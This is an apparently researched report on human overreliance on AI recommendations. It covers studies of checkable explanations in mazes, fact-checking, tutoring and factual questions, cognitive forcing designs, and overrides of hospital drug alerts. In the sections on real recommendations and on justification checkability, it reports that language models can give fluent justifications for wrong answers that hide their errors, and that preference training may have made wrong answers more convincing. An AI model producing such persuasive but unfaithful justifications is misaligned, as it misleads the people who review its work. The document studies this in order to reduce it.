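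Study 5 measured how much 76 participants valued explanations. They chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing one that also had an explanation for a smaller payment, which started at 50 credits. After each choice, the software adjusted the smaller payment to find the amount at which the participant valued both options equally. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for written directions, a difference of about 2 cents a maze, or nearly a fifth of the full payment.

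### When an explanation saves work

Let *s* be the time it takes to do a task alone and *e* the time it takes to check the system's explanation. A person can do either to find out whether the recommendation is right, so the time *v* needed to check the recommendation is the smaller of *s* and *e*. The explanation therefore saves *s* − *e* if checking it is quicker than doing the task, and nothing otherwise.

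If a small maze takes 10 seconds to solve and its highlighted route takes 8 seconds to follow, the route saves 2 seconds, which will hardly change anyone's behaviour. If a large maze takes 3 minutes to solve and its highlighted route takes 15 seconds to follow, the route saves 2 minutes 45 seconds. Written directions for the large maze might take 3 minutes to follow and so save no time.

An explanation must be quick to check, but it must also look different when the recommendation is wrong, as a route through a wall does. Otherwise the person can read it in seconds and learn nothing about whether to accept the recommendation. An explanation that meets both requirements is checkable, and on this account checkability is what makes explanations useful against overreliance.

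This could explain the earlier disappointing results. In one experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss, people answered questions about a text, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the text. In another, people estimated the calories in a meal from a photo, and the explanation listed ingredients whose calories they would have to estimate and add up.

The researchers had run into the same problem before the mazes, in two studies where people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They stopped both studies early because there was no sign of a large effect. They attribute this to the text being easy to skim, even in the harder version, which had five paragraphs instead of one. In one of the studies, at least 7 of the 17 people who did the harder version without highlights reported skimming, scanning or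 searching.

That is plausible but hard to disprove, because whenever an explanation fails to reduce overreliance, one can say afterwards that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard to check. A stricter test would separately time people doing the task and checking the explanation, then use the difference to predict when overreliance will decrease.

Explanations that pass such a test may be rare. In an interview for *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), Helena Vasconcelos said that developers have few techniques that take much less work to verify than doing the task by hand, and that "maybe we need to build some."

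### How real recommendations differ from mazes

A route through a wall is an unusually clear error. Anyone can recognise it without training, and a single crossing proves the route wrong. A caseworker deciding whether someone's poor health outweighs the reasons for detaining them has no equally clear sign that a recommendation is wrong.

The explanations in the mazes were also designed to be faithful. The route always led to the suggested exit, and it was always broken when that exit was wrong. A language model, however, can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer with no visible error, and that justification may have little to do with how the model reached the answer.

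The participants had little at stake. Nobody would lose their benefits if a participant chose the wrong exit, and the most participants could earn by being careful was 50 cents a maze. Professionals might check more because their mistakes matter more, or less because they have a queue to clear. The participants also didn't have to fill in a form, answer to a supervisor or risk blame when they rejected a suggestion, so the studies provide evidence about the burden of checking a suggestion but not the burden of rejecting one.

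The simulated AI was wrong 20 percent of the time, and participants had practised with it. Checking finds an error less often in an office where only 5 percent of recommendations are wrong.

### Fact-checking with the evidence on the screen

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 online participants to review an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The system had judged half of them wrongly. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw the verdict, the system's certainty and two boxes that opened to show the evidence documents. They had up to five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

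One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and the third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. For the windmill claim, the explanation of the verdict quoted a passage from the evidence about a good site recovering the energy in three years or less. Participants could open the document and look for it.

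Sixty-four percent of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used 73 percent of the correct verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either rate.

People did read less when they had a written explanation. In the two groups with one, 55 and 57 percent opened every document, compared with 83 percent in the group without. Some participants seem to have treated the explanation as a summary of the evidence. This did no measurable harm here, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents and a mismatch was easy to notice. Warren and colleagues warn that selective quotation could mislead people, especially when documents are longer.

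The pilot sessions fit the maze theory well. At first, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true or false, and people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The two documents on the screen were short, so people could easily do the task without a recommendation. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit to direct attention back to the AI.

Because everyone had the evidence, the study doesn't show how many wrong verdicts people would have used without it. Participants could also choose "do more research" without having to do any. They turned down about a quarter of the correct verdicts, and in a newsroom each of those rejections would have meant extra work.

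### Written reasons for judging a tutor's praise

The tutoring study gave a less encouraging result. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judge whether a tutor's message to a student was effective praise, meaning praise for the student's effort and not just "good job". GPT-4 labelled each message and was right in 16 of every 20 cases. Participants worked with no AI, with the label alone, and with the label plus written reasoning, highlighted phrases or both.

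Written reasoning increased overreliance. Averaged over both groups, with and without highlights, people accepted about 72 percent of the wrong labels when they had no written reasoning and 78 percent when they did. Written reasoning also reduced underreliance, with the share of correct labels people rejected falling from about 16 percent to 13 percent. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and accuracy didn't change significantly. Highlighting had no significant effect on either kind of mistake.

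Some of the apparent overreliance was not due to the AI, because some people who agreed with a wrong label would have made the same mistake alone. The messages that GPT-4 got wrong were hard cases, and without AI help, participants misjudged slightly more than half of them.

The explanations probably didn't help because the messages were short, which left little work to save. Participants took about 7 seconds per message without AI, about 6 with only a label, and between 10 and 13 with reasoning, highlights or both. Adding an explanation to the label nearly doubled the time people spent, which comes to roughly a quarter of an hour more for 200 messages.

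The reasoning also gave people little to check. Whether a message is effective praise is a matter of judgement, and an argument for the wrong judgement can sound as good as one for the right one. Highlighted phrases showed which words GPT-4 had picked out, but not whether those words made the praise effective, whereas a highlighted line in the mazes exposed the mistake itself. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers in food science, cites a study that found a similar problem. Even experts in knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks of linked items, could trust wrong answers too much when a helpful-looking diagram came with them.

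### Source links, passages and explanations

Chat assistants often add both an explanation and links to sources to their answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied the two separately. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The table shows how often people submitted the same answer as Theta.

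| Shown with the answer | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Agreement when Theta was right | Time per question when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% | 0.89 minutes |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | 1.05 minutes |
| Source links | 68.2% | 73.4% | 1.39 minutes |
| Explanation and source links | 76.9% | 79.9% | 1.44 minutes |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, as a check should. The links added about half a minute per wrong answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, takes this as evidence that cues that make an answer easier to verify work differently from cues that make it look more authoritative.

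However, 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link, and sources were opened in only about a quarter of the cases where one was available. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so part of this gap may reflect differences between those who clicked and those who didn't. People also spent about twice as long on a question when they clicked.

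The participants in the fact-checking study opened evidence far more often. Warren and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the documents opened inside the task rather than on another website. That would fit the maze results, but the task was also explicitly about checking. To isolate the effect of the extra click, researchers would have to give two groups the same questions and documents and change only where the documents open.

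In the study by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, much like a maze route that goes through a wall. One supported the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is roughly half. People still agreed with 69.7 percent of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3 percent when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions appeared by chance in only three questions, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference. An error on the screen can still be easy to miss, because comparing two numbers is harder than following a line through a maze.

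People can accept fewer errors and still get worse results overall. Based on the table's figures, source links alone give the highest overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 57 percent of the time. Above that, links with an explanation do better because people accept more of the right answers. This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad and assumes that people would behave the same with a more accurate assistant. An organisation mainly worried about wrongful suspensions might still prefer links alone.

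Links lead to whole documents, which take time to search. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested two shortcuts at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Participants checked details that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30 percent of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

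Both shortcuts were faster than searching the article. People who saw the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as people with the full text, whereas people who saw explanations accepted more answers and missed more errors. Showing the paragraphs is the clearest case here of making a check faster without much loss of accuracy. It seems to work best for simple details, and Irons and colleagues suggest giving people the whole article when the answer is more complex. A paragraph can show that a study took place in Scotland, not Canada, but it may not show that a summary of the main findings left out something from another page.

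The explanations were at a disadvantage because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, though it sometimes flagged a wrong answer anyway. Explanations from a model told to look for mistakes might have done better, but the reader would then depend on a second AI judgement rather than the source.

### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

Designers could test for checkability directly. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of whether a justification helps readers to tell right answers from wrong ones. They first ask a rater to judge each answer without the justification. They then sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly. The score is the average of the rater's accuracy in the four groups once the justification is visible:

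v_bal = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Each *v* is the share of correct judgements in one group. If a model is right 90 percent of the time and a rater accepts every answer, the rater is correct in 90 percent of cases. But the rater scores 1 in the two groups of right answers and 0 in the two groups of wrong ones, so v_bal is 0.5. A justification that always led to the correct judgement would have a v_bal of 1.

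Three AI models did most of the rating in the study. To check whether the models could reasonably stand in for people, Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition-level maths problems. They found moderate agreement between the students and the models. The students were right 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 percent when they also saw the model's working, so the extra reading did not help them on average.

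Of the seven models tested, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the most accurate tended to have some of the lowest scores for how checkable their justifications were, mainly because raters were worse at spotting their wrong answers. Training on human preferences may contribute to this. After one small model was trained this way, raters' accuracy on a group of hard-to-spot wrong answers to school maths problems fell from 72 to 60 percent. The researchers think the training made the wrong answers more fluent and removed clues that they were wrong. All of these models are at least a year old, so the scores may not carry over to current ones, but the results give no reason to expect that justifications will become easier to check just because models become more accurate.

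The two methods that worked added new information to the justifications, while rewording them or adding statements of confidence didn't help. For maths, the model compared its solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they differed. For factual questions, the justification included the results of an outside fact-check. In a benefits office, the equivalent would be to show the income on a claimant's payslip next to the income they declared. A caseworker can compare two figures in seconds, but would still have to read the whole file to check a well-written paragraph about why the claim looks suspicious.

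## Cognitive forcing experiments: making people think before they accept

Whereas the maze experiments were designed to make a recommendation easier to check, cognitive forcing makes it harder to accept one without reading it. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. Designers of AI tools have mostly applied it by making people wait for the AI's answer, ask for it, or decide for themselves before seeing it.

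Having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation comes closest to making the total effort of accepting it equal to that of questioning it. A caseworker who has already read the file and reached a conclusion has done the same work whether or not the recommendation agrees, but this also means the recommendation saves no time.

A wait delays reviewers who reject a recommendation as much as those who accept it, so it doesn't by itself narrow the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting. It does let reviewers check the recommendation during time they would lose anyway, if they spend the wait looking at the file.

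The main change is that the AI's recommendation no longer appears by default. People can ask for it with one click.

### The founding experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared all three designs with ordinary explanations. For each of a series of meal photos, 199 online participants chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else, a mistake participants could spot by looking at the photo.

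Each participant did two blocks of 13 meals, with a different design in each. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people either made their own choice and could revise it after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. Some blocks had no AI.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
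|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: chose the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals: chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All meals: right ingredient and best replacement | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance on the AI in choosing which ingredient to replace. On the full decision, which included the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, which was not statistically significant. On the meals the AI got wrong, people did much worse even with forcing than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

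Forcing did not improve overall performance. Buçinca and colleagues did not report separately how often people followed correct suggestions, but the averages imply that forcing made them slightly less likely to do so. When the AI was right, people seem to have chosen the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time with ordinary explanations and 67 percent with forcing. These are rough estimates, and the 5-point gap could be partly chance, but such a drop would explain why the 19-point gain when the AI was wrong almost disappeared in the total.

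When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least and found most difficult. This correlation doesn't show that unpopular designs work better, since people who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less. Average trust was 3.91 out of 5 with ordinary explanations and 3.72 with forcing, which was not a significant difference. When the AI was right, people did worse with systems they found difficult or complex.

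The researchers also tested whether forcing helps some people more than others by splitting participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. Forcing reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient from 77 to 57 percent among those who scored high. Among those who scored low, it fell from 50 to 37 percent, which was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing may widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this is thin, because on the meals the AI got wrong, both groups chose the right ingredient more often with forcing, by 21 and 17 points.

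The paper doesn't report how long each decision took. The 30-second wait alone would add six and a half minutes to a block of 13 meals, and the study took people 15 minutes on average.

This was a favourable test of cognitive forcing, because people had everything they needed in the photo and their own knowledge of food. A caseworker who thinks about a recommendation for 30 seconds without opening the file learns nothing new about the case. If the file takes 4 minutes to read, the office still has to make checking quicker.

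### Two questions about an AI's plan

AI systems now often show a plan before they carry out a task, and a person has to judge whether the whole approach is right. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions in this situation with 214 online participants. Each participant reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

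After first looking at the plan, participants in one group picked a step and said what the AI had assumed in choosing it. They could select from suggested answers or write their own. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. Others answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". All participants then wrote feedback, which the researchers used to judge who had noticed the fault.

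People overrelied least when asked the question about assumptions and most when asked the "what if" question, and the difference was significant. But neither group differed significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed". Answering both questions didn't significantly reduce overreliance either, although people rated the pair as more helpful than either question alone.

The result is also less secure because Ghosh and colleagues ran a second analysis, adjusted for the task and participants' traits, that reversed the order of the groups. Adjusted accuracy was 33 percent with the assumptions question, 52 percent in the control group and 58 percent with the "what if" question. They call the two analyses consistent and don't explain the reversal. The second analysis may have swapped right and wrong answers, since it also reversed the difficulty of the tasks. People were less accurate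 on the faulty plans in the raw results but more accurate on them in the adjusted ones. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is a reason to test questions about assumptions further, but not to build them into an office system.

If the raw result holds, delay can't easily explain it, because both questions interrupted people and required an answer. More likely, the two questions drew people's attention to different things. In separate interviews, one participant skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking. When asked about assumptions, this person went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed access to information missing from the source material.

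A "what if" question is easier to answer without finding the mistake than a question about where the information came from. Suppose a benefits system asks a caseworker what would happen if the claimant's income figure were wrong. The caseworker can correctly answer that the office would mistakenly suspend the payments, without looking at the figure. If the system asks where the figure came from, the caseworker goes to the payslip to answer.

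The experiment doesn't include decision times. Participants reported similar overall workloads in all four groups, but that isn't the same as taking equally long.

### Thinking compared with waiting

To separate the effect of thinking from the effect of waiting, researchers need two groups that wait equally long, only one of which has to think. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Who Thinks First?* with 398 people who wrote a short essay about the four-day working week. One group had an ordinary chatbot from the start. A second began with a tutor-like assistant and could switch to the ordinary chatbot only after writing down a position and a supporting argument. A third could switch at a time copied from someone in the second group, regardless of what they had written by then. A fourth had no AI.

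Both delays reduced copying by about the same amount. Text copied word for word from the AI made up 47 percent of the average essay with the ordinary chatbot, 27 percent when people had to write an argument first and 25 percent when they only had to wait. Making people wait seems to have been enough to reduce copying.

Participants then judged eight AI-written passages, half of them flawed, without AI help. Those who had earned the switch by writing finished faster than those who had waited, and were better at naming the type of any error they found. But they were no better at telling sound passages from flawed ones. Across all four groups, people recognised only 49 percent of the flawed passages. So the study gives some evidence that thinking first makes later judgement more efficient, but not that it helps people catch more errors.

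The comparison was also weaker than Su and colleagues intended. They recruited the waiting group later and separately, and 34 of its 94 members submitted their essays without getting the switch, 14 of them because of a software fault. Of the 60 who got it, 16 still had an empty page at that point.

The time results are more encouraging, as total time did not differ significantly between the groups. People who had to write an argument first spent longer on the essay but less time judging the passages. An office could hope for a similar result only if thinking early saves work later in the case, and a single yes-or-no decision may involve no later work.

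Smaller obstacles inside a conversation can slow people down considerably. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people wrote paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with six modified chatbots. With an ordinary chatbot, a paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average. A chatbot that answered only with questions added 2.96 minutes, and one that required prompts of at least 20 words and gave short replies added 3.41. With each of the six modified chatbots, people took longer on average than when they wrote without AI.

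Chen and Gero did not measure overreliance, but they did observe how participants spent the extra effort. Some found the questions helped them develop their own argument. One participant, using a chatbot that hid its answer again after 15 seconds, was preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info". Another met the 20-word minimum by typing long strings of single letters. Caseworkers who have to fill in a text box before accepting a recommendation could easily do something similar, just as users of the Home Office tool often chose "not listed" as their reason for rejecting one.

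A delay alone can still help. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment did not do significantly worse than the other forcing designs, and a 10-second pause reduced overreliance in an experiment described below. A delay gives people time to think without prompting them to consider anything specific.

### Forcing only some decisions

If forcing is slow and catches errors only occasionally, one remedy is to apply it only where it is likely to help. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 100 people who answered 60 multiple-choice questions on four subjects. Participants could click a button to see a language model's answer. In the friction group, people who had outscored the model on a subject in a warm-up quiz had to click again on an extra screen, which compared their estimated score with the model's and asked whether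 they really wanted to see its answer.

People in the friction group looked at the model's answers significantly less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. They also looked less often at its answers about biology, where the extra screen never appeared because nobody had outscored the model in the quiz. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who learned of the model's weakness in one subject assumed it was weak in others, or became more confident in themselves. Both explanations fit what participants said about their own and the model's performance.

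This spillover matters for any office that plans to make caseworkers stop and think on only some cases, because interrupting a tenth of the queue may change how they treat the rest. In this experiment, people used the AI less on all cases, but the extra screen also displayed a message that the AI performed worse than they did. Without that message, caseworkers might instead rely on the AI more when they aren't interrupted, if they come to assume that no interruption means the recommendation is safe.

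The study measured how often people looked at the AI's answer, not how often they accepted a wrong one, so it doesn't show that the friction reduced overreliance. Some participants looked only out of curiosity or to confirm an answer they already had. The main text gives no decision times, though a second click and a short message would take a few seconds.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, chose when to intervene based on the user's trust. Participants worked through 30 problems, which were science questions for members of the public and diagnoses for doctors. For each problem, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

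Doctors' trust in the AI was associated with both kinds of mistake. When their first answer differed from the AI's, doctors with high trust accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent when their trust was higher.

The researchers therefore tested a different remedy for each mistake. When trust was above 8, the system listed one or two reasons why its own answer might be wrong. When trust was below 5, it gave an argument for its answer and made people wait 15 seconds before deciding. Each remedy reduced the mistake it targeted, among both doctors and the public. Showing counter-arguments on every problem helped less. When the AI overstated its confidence, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-arguments than with none, perhaps because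 they had stopped reading them closely.

Srinivasan and Thomason also used the science questions to test pauses without any argument. When trust was high, a 10-second pause after the AI's answer appeared reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, showing "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the answer did not lead people to accept more good advice. The two pauses were meant to correct opposite mistakes, so these results don't show that a pause works better after the answer than before it.

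The combined method also worked with a real language model, the small Llama-3.1-8B from 2024. Overreliance fell from 56.4 to 42.4 percent among people with high trust, and underreliance fell from 65.1 to 44.4 percent among people with low trust. The paper's main text gives the imposed delays but not the total time people took.

An office would struggle to copy this set-up. Participants learned the right answer seconds after each decision, whereas a caseworker may learn of a mistake months later or never. Participants also rated their trust after every problem. The researchers tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, but none of their five methods reliably detected high or low trust.

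A more basic problem with the approach is that the system can't determine whether a reviewer has good reason to be suspicious, so showing supporting arguments will sometimes lead people to accept a mistake. Trust can also be high because the AI is reliable. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing a person's trust with the system's actual reliability, which makes more sense than using a fixed threshold, but the office has to know the system's error rate.

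### Competing cases instead of one answer

A system that lists reasons against its own answer still recommends that answer. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed removing the recommendation, an approach he called evaluative AI. The person names a possible answer, and the system presents the evidence for and against it. A doctor who suspects pneumonia would see which symptoms fit and which don't, and could then ask about bronchitis.

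This would remove the default, so there would be no recommendation to accept with one click. It would also remove the extra blame that, in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, people face for going against advice. But the person would have to think of the right answer to ask about and read evidence on every case, including the easy ones.

Miller's original paper was a conceptual argument with no experiment. Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of the proposal in 2024 and found that people decided more accurately and relied less on the AI than when it gave recommendations, though they also rejected slightly more good advice.

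Federico Cabitza and colleagues have developed "judicial" protocols for clinicians on a similar principle. The system presents arguments for competing diagnoses, as opposing lawyers would, and the clinician decides between them. In the same group's 2024 study of a related design, 16 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in X-rays, gave a first diagnosis and then saw similar past cases for each possible answer. They became more confident, but their accuracy did not notably improve.

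### Slowing everyone to catch a few errors

The main objection to forcing is that it slows down every decision although only a few recommendations are wrong. In the caseworker's queue, for example, only ten of the 200 recommendations are wrong. The table compares a 30-second wait on every case with the same wait on 20 selected cases that contain five of the ten errors. It assumes that forcing has the same effects as in the meal experiment, a gain of 19 points when the AI is wrong and a loss of 5 points when it is right.

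| | All 200 cases | 20 selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent waiting | 100 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Extra errors corrected | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| Right recommendations lost | 9.5 | 0.75 |

On these figures, forcing every decision does more harm than good unless accepting a wrong recommendation is at least five times as bad as rejecting a right one. That may well be so for a wrongful detention, but probably not for a typo in an address. If all mistakes are equally bad, forcing improves accuracy only where more than about 21 percent of recommendations are wrong. The numbers come from a meal-planning task and a rough estimate of the loss on good advice, so an office would need to measure its own. But if its system is accurate, even a small loss on right recommendations can still outweigh a large gain on the few wrong ones.

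The usual reply is that designers can reserve forcing for selected cases. Buçinca and colleagues suggested this themselves, and *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) proposes, as a design idea rather than an experimental result, "calibrated friction" that increases with the risk of relying on an output. For example, a system could ask for confirmation only when its sources conflict or the decision has serious consequences.

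How well this works depends on which cases are selected, as with checking a selected tenth of the queue. On twenty cases chosen at random, forcing would do as badly per case as it does on the whole queue. The AI's stated confidence may not be enough to select cases by, as Ahuja's test on real fund filings showed. Selecting by consequences is easier, because the office usually knows in advance that detaining someone is more serious than changing how they report. Hospitals do something like this when they nearly block a few dangerous prescriptions.

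Blind second decisions on a random sample of cases, as suggested earlier for the Home Office, would show how many errors the selection misses and whether caseworkers have become less careful with cases that go through without an interruption. These experiments can't show whether caseworkers in an office would become less careful, because people used each design for an hour or so at most, not every working day.

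## Hospital drug alerts: easy overrides and near-blocks

Doctors have worked with automated warnings every day for more than 20 years, far longer than anyone used the designs in the forcing experiments. When a doctor enters a prescription into a hospital's ordering system, software checks it against the patient's record, including current drugs and known allergies. If the order matches a rule, for example because two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding, an alert interrupts the doctor.

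A drug alert in effect recommends not prescribing the drug as ordered. The doctor can accept the recommendation by cancelling or changing the order, or reject it by going ahead, which hospitals call overriding the alert. Rejecting usually takes less effort than accepting, whereas in the Home Office tool accepting is easier. Overriding often takes a click or two, while heeding an alert can mean choosing another drug or working out a new dose.

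### Notices, reasons and blocks

A passive notice appears on the screen and needs no response. A "soft stop" interrupts the doctor, who can dismiss it, often by choosing a reason from a menu. A "hard stop" blocks the order. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, also describes a "nearly hard stop", which blocks the order unless the doctor certifies, through a deliberately inconvenient process, that the patient needs it.

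An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai uses three similar levels. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions that the hospital's software flagged in 2024, about 5 percent of the total. "Stopped" in the table means the hospital did not issue the flagged prescription, often because the doctor revised it.

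| Level | What the doctor had to do to keep the prescription unchanged | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Write a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Not allowed | 3,427 | 96.9% |

Doctors apparently heed alerts much more when ignoring them takes work. But the hospital chose the alert level for each kind of problem, so the three groups of prescriptions may differ in other ways. Doctors also seem much more likely to heed an alert when the problem is easy to fix. The hospital stopped 68 percent of the prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency, which a doctor can correct by changing a number, but only 2 percent of those flagged because the drug didn't suit the recorded condition.

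### Justified and mistaken overrides

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8 percent of the alerts on average, and the rate in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. An earlier meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found an average of 90 percent.

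Many of these overrides are justified. Two drugs may interact in general but pose little risk to a particular patient, for example one who has taken them together for years. If the doctor should have changed the order, the override is a mistake and a case of underreliance. To tell justified overrides from mistaken ones, researchers usually have pharmacists or doctors review the patient's record and judge each override against written criteria.

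Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that the share of overrides that were justified ranged from 29 to 100 percent across 23 studies. If doctors override 80 of every 100 alerts, between zero and about 56 of those overrides could be mistaken. In one of the studies, Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode 77 percent of allergy alerts and 78 percent of kidney function alerts. Reviewers judged 92 percent of the allergy overrides justified, but only 12 percent of the kidney ones. A hospital that looked only at override rates would think the two kinds of alert were about equally unhelpful.

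The ordering system at two Saudi hospitals produced large numbers of unnecessary alerts. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) counted 4.4 million alerts in two and a half years, of which doctors overrode 95.2 percent. Almost 80 percent were warnings about duplicate drugs. A doctor who made up a 9-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could trigger several such warnings. For inpatients, the system produced more than three alerts per drug ordered.

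Two pharmacists judged 79 percent of a sample of 307 overrides justified, although the figure was 59 percent in a pilot with 92 alerts. Overrides of "new drug allergy" alerts were the least often judged justified, at 43 percent. These alerts can warn of a life-threatening reaction, but a doctor who has just dismissed several warnings about tablet strengths may dismiss them too. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes overriding as a habit that false alarms can create.

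Even without such a habit, the cost condition given earlier would lead a busy doctor to dismiss mostly useless alerts unread.

### Do the alerts help patients?

For *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues had pharmacists review more than 2,000 patient charts at five Australian hospitals. Two of the hospitals introduced electronic records with interaction alerts, and three introduced electronic records without them. The alerts made no significant difference to harm or to clinically relevant interactions. Of 37,229 potential interactions, 200 harmed the patient, or about one in 186. If every potential interaction triggered an alert that took 10 seconds to read, doctors would spend 31 minutes reading for each harmful one, which would be worthwhile if it prevented the harm.

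Reviews disagree about the wider evidence. In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) found only eight controlled studies, with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts modestly influenced prescribing but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The estimate is imprecise, compatible with anything from 44 percent lower to 34 percent higher odds of such an interaction.

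In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies of all kinds of prescribing alerts and reached more positive conclusions. Prescribing improved in 58 of the studies, and most of the few that measured patients' health also found a benefit. However, more than half were before-and-after studies, and most failed the reviewers' quality criteria. Holbrook and colleagues selected studies more strictly, so their review is the better guide to interaction alerts. Bell and colleagues give some reason to think that other kinds, such as alerts about laboratory results, do more good.

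Hospitals are nevertheless reluctant to turn alerts off. In Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, Melissa Baysari said her team had struggled to find hospitals willing to go without interaction alerts, because everyone assumed they worked. She also argued that adding alerts shifts responsibility from the organisation to the clinician, who gets blamed for dismissing an important one. An extra alert places little burden on the hospital but takes up doctors' time.

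### The near-hard stop for warfarin

If doctors dismiss an important alert along with the trivial ones, a hospital can make that alert harder to override. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial from August 2006 to February 2007 and published the results in 2010. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe it in detail in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*.

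The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter, so the warning had much stronger evidence behind it than most.

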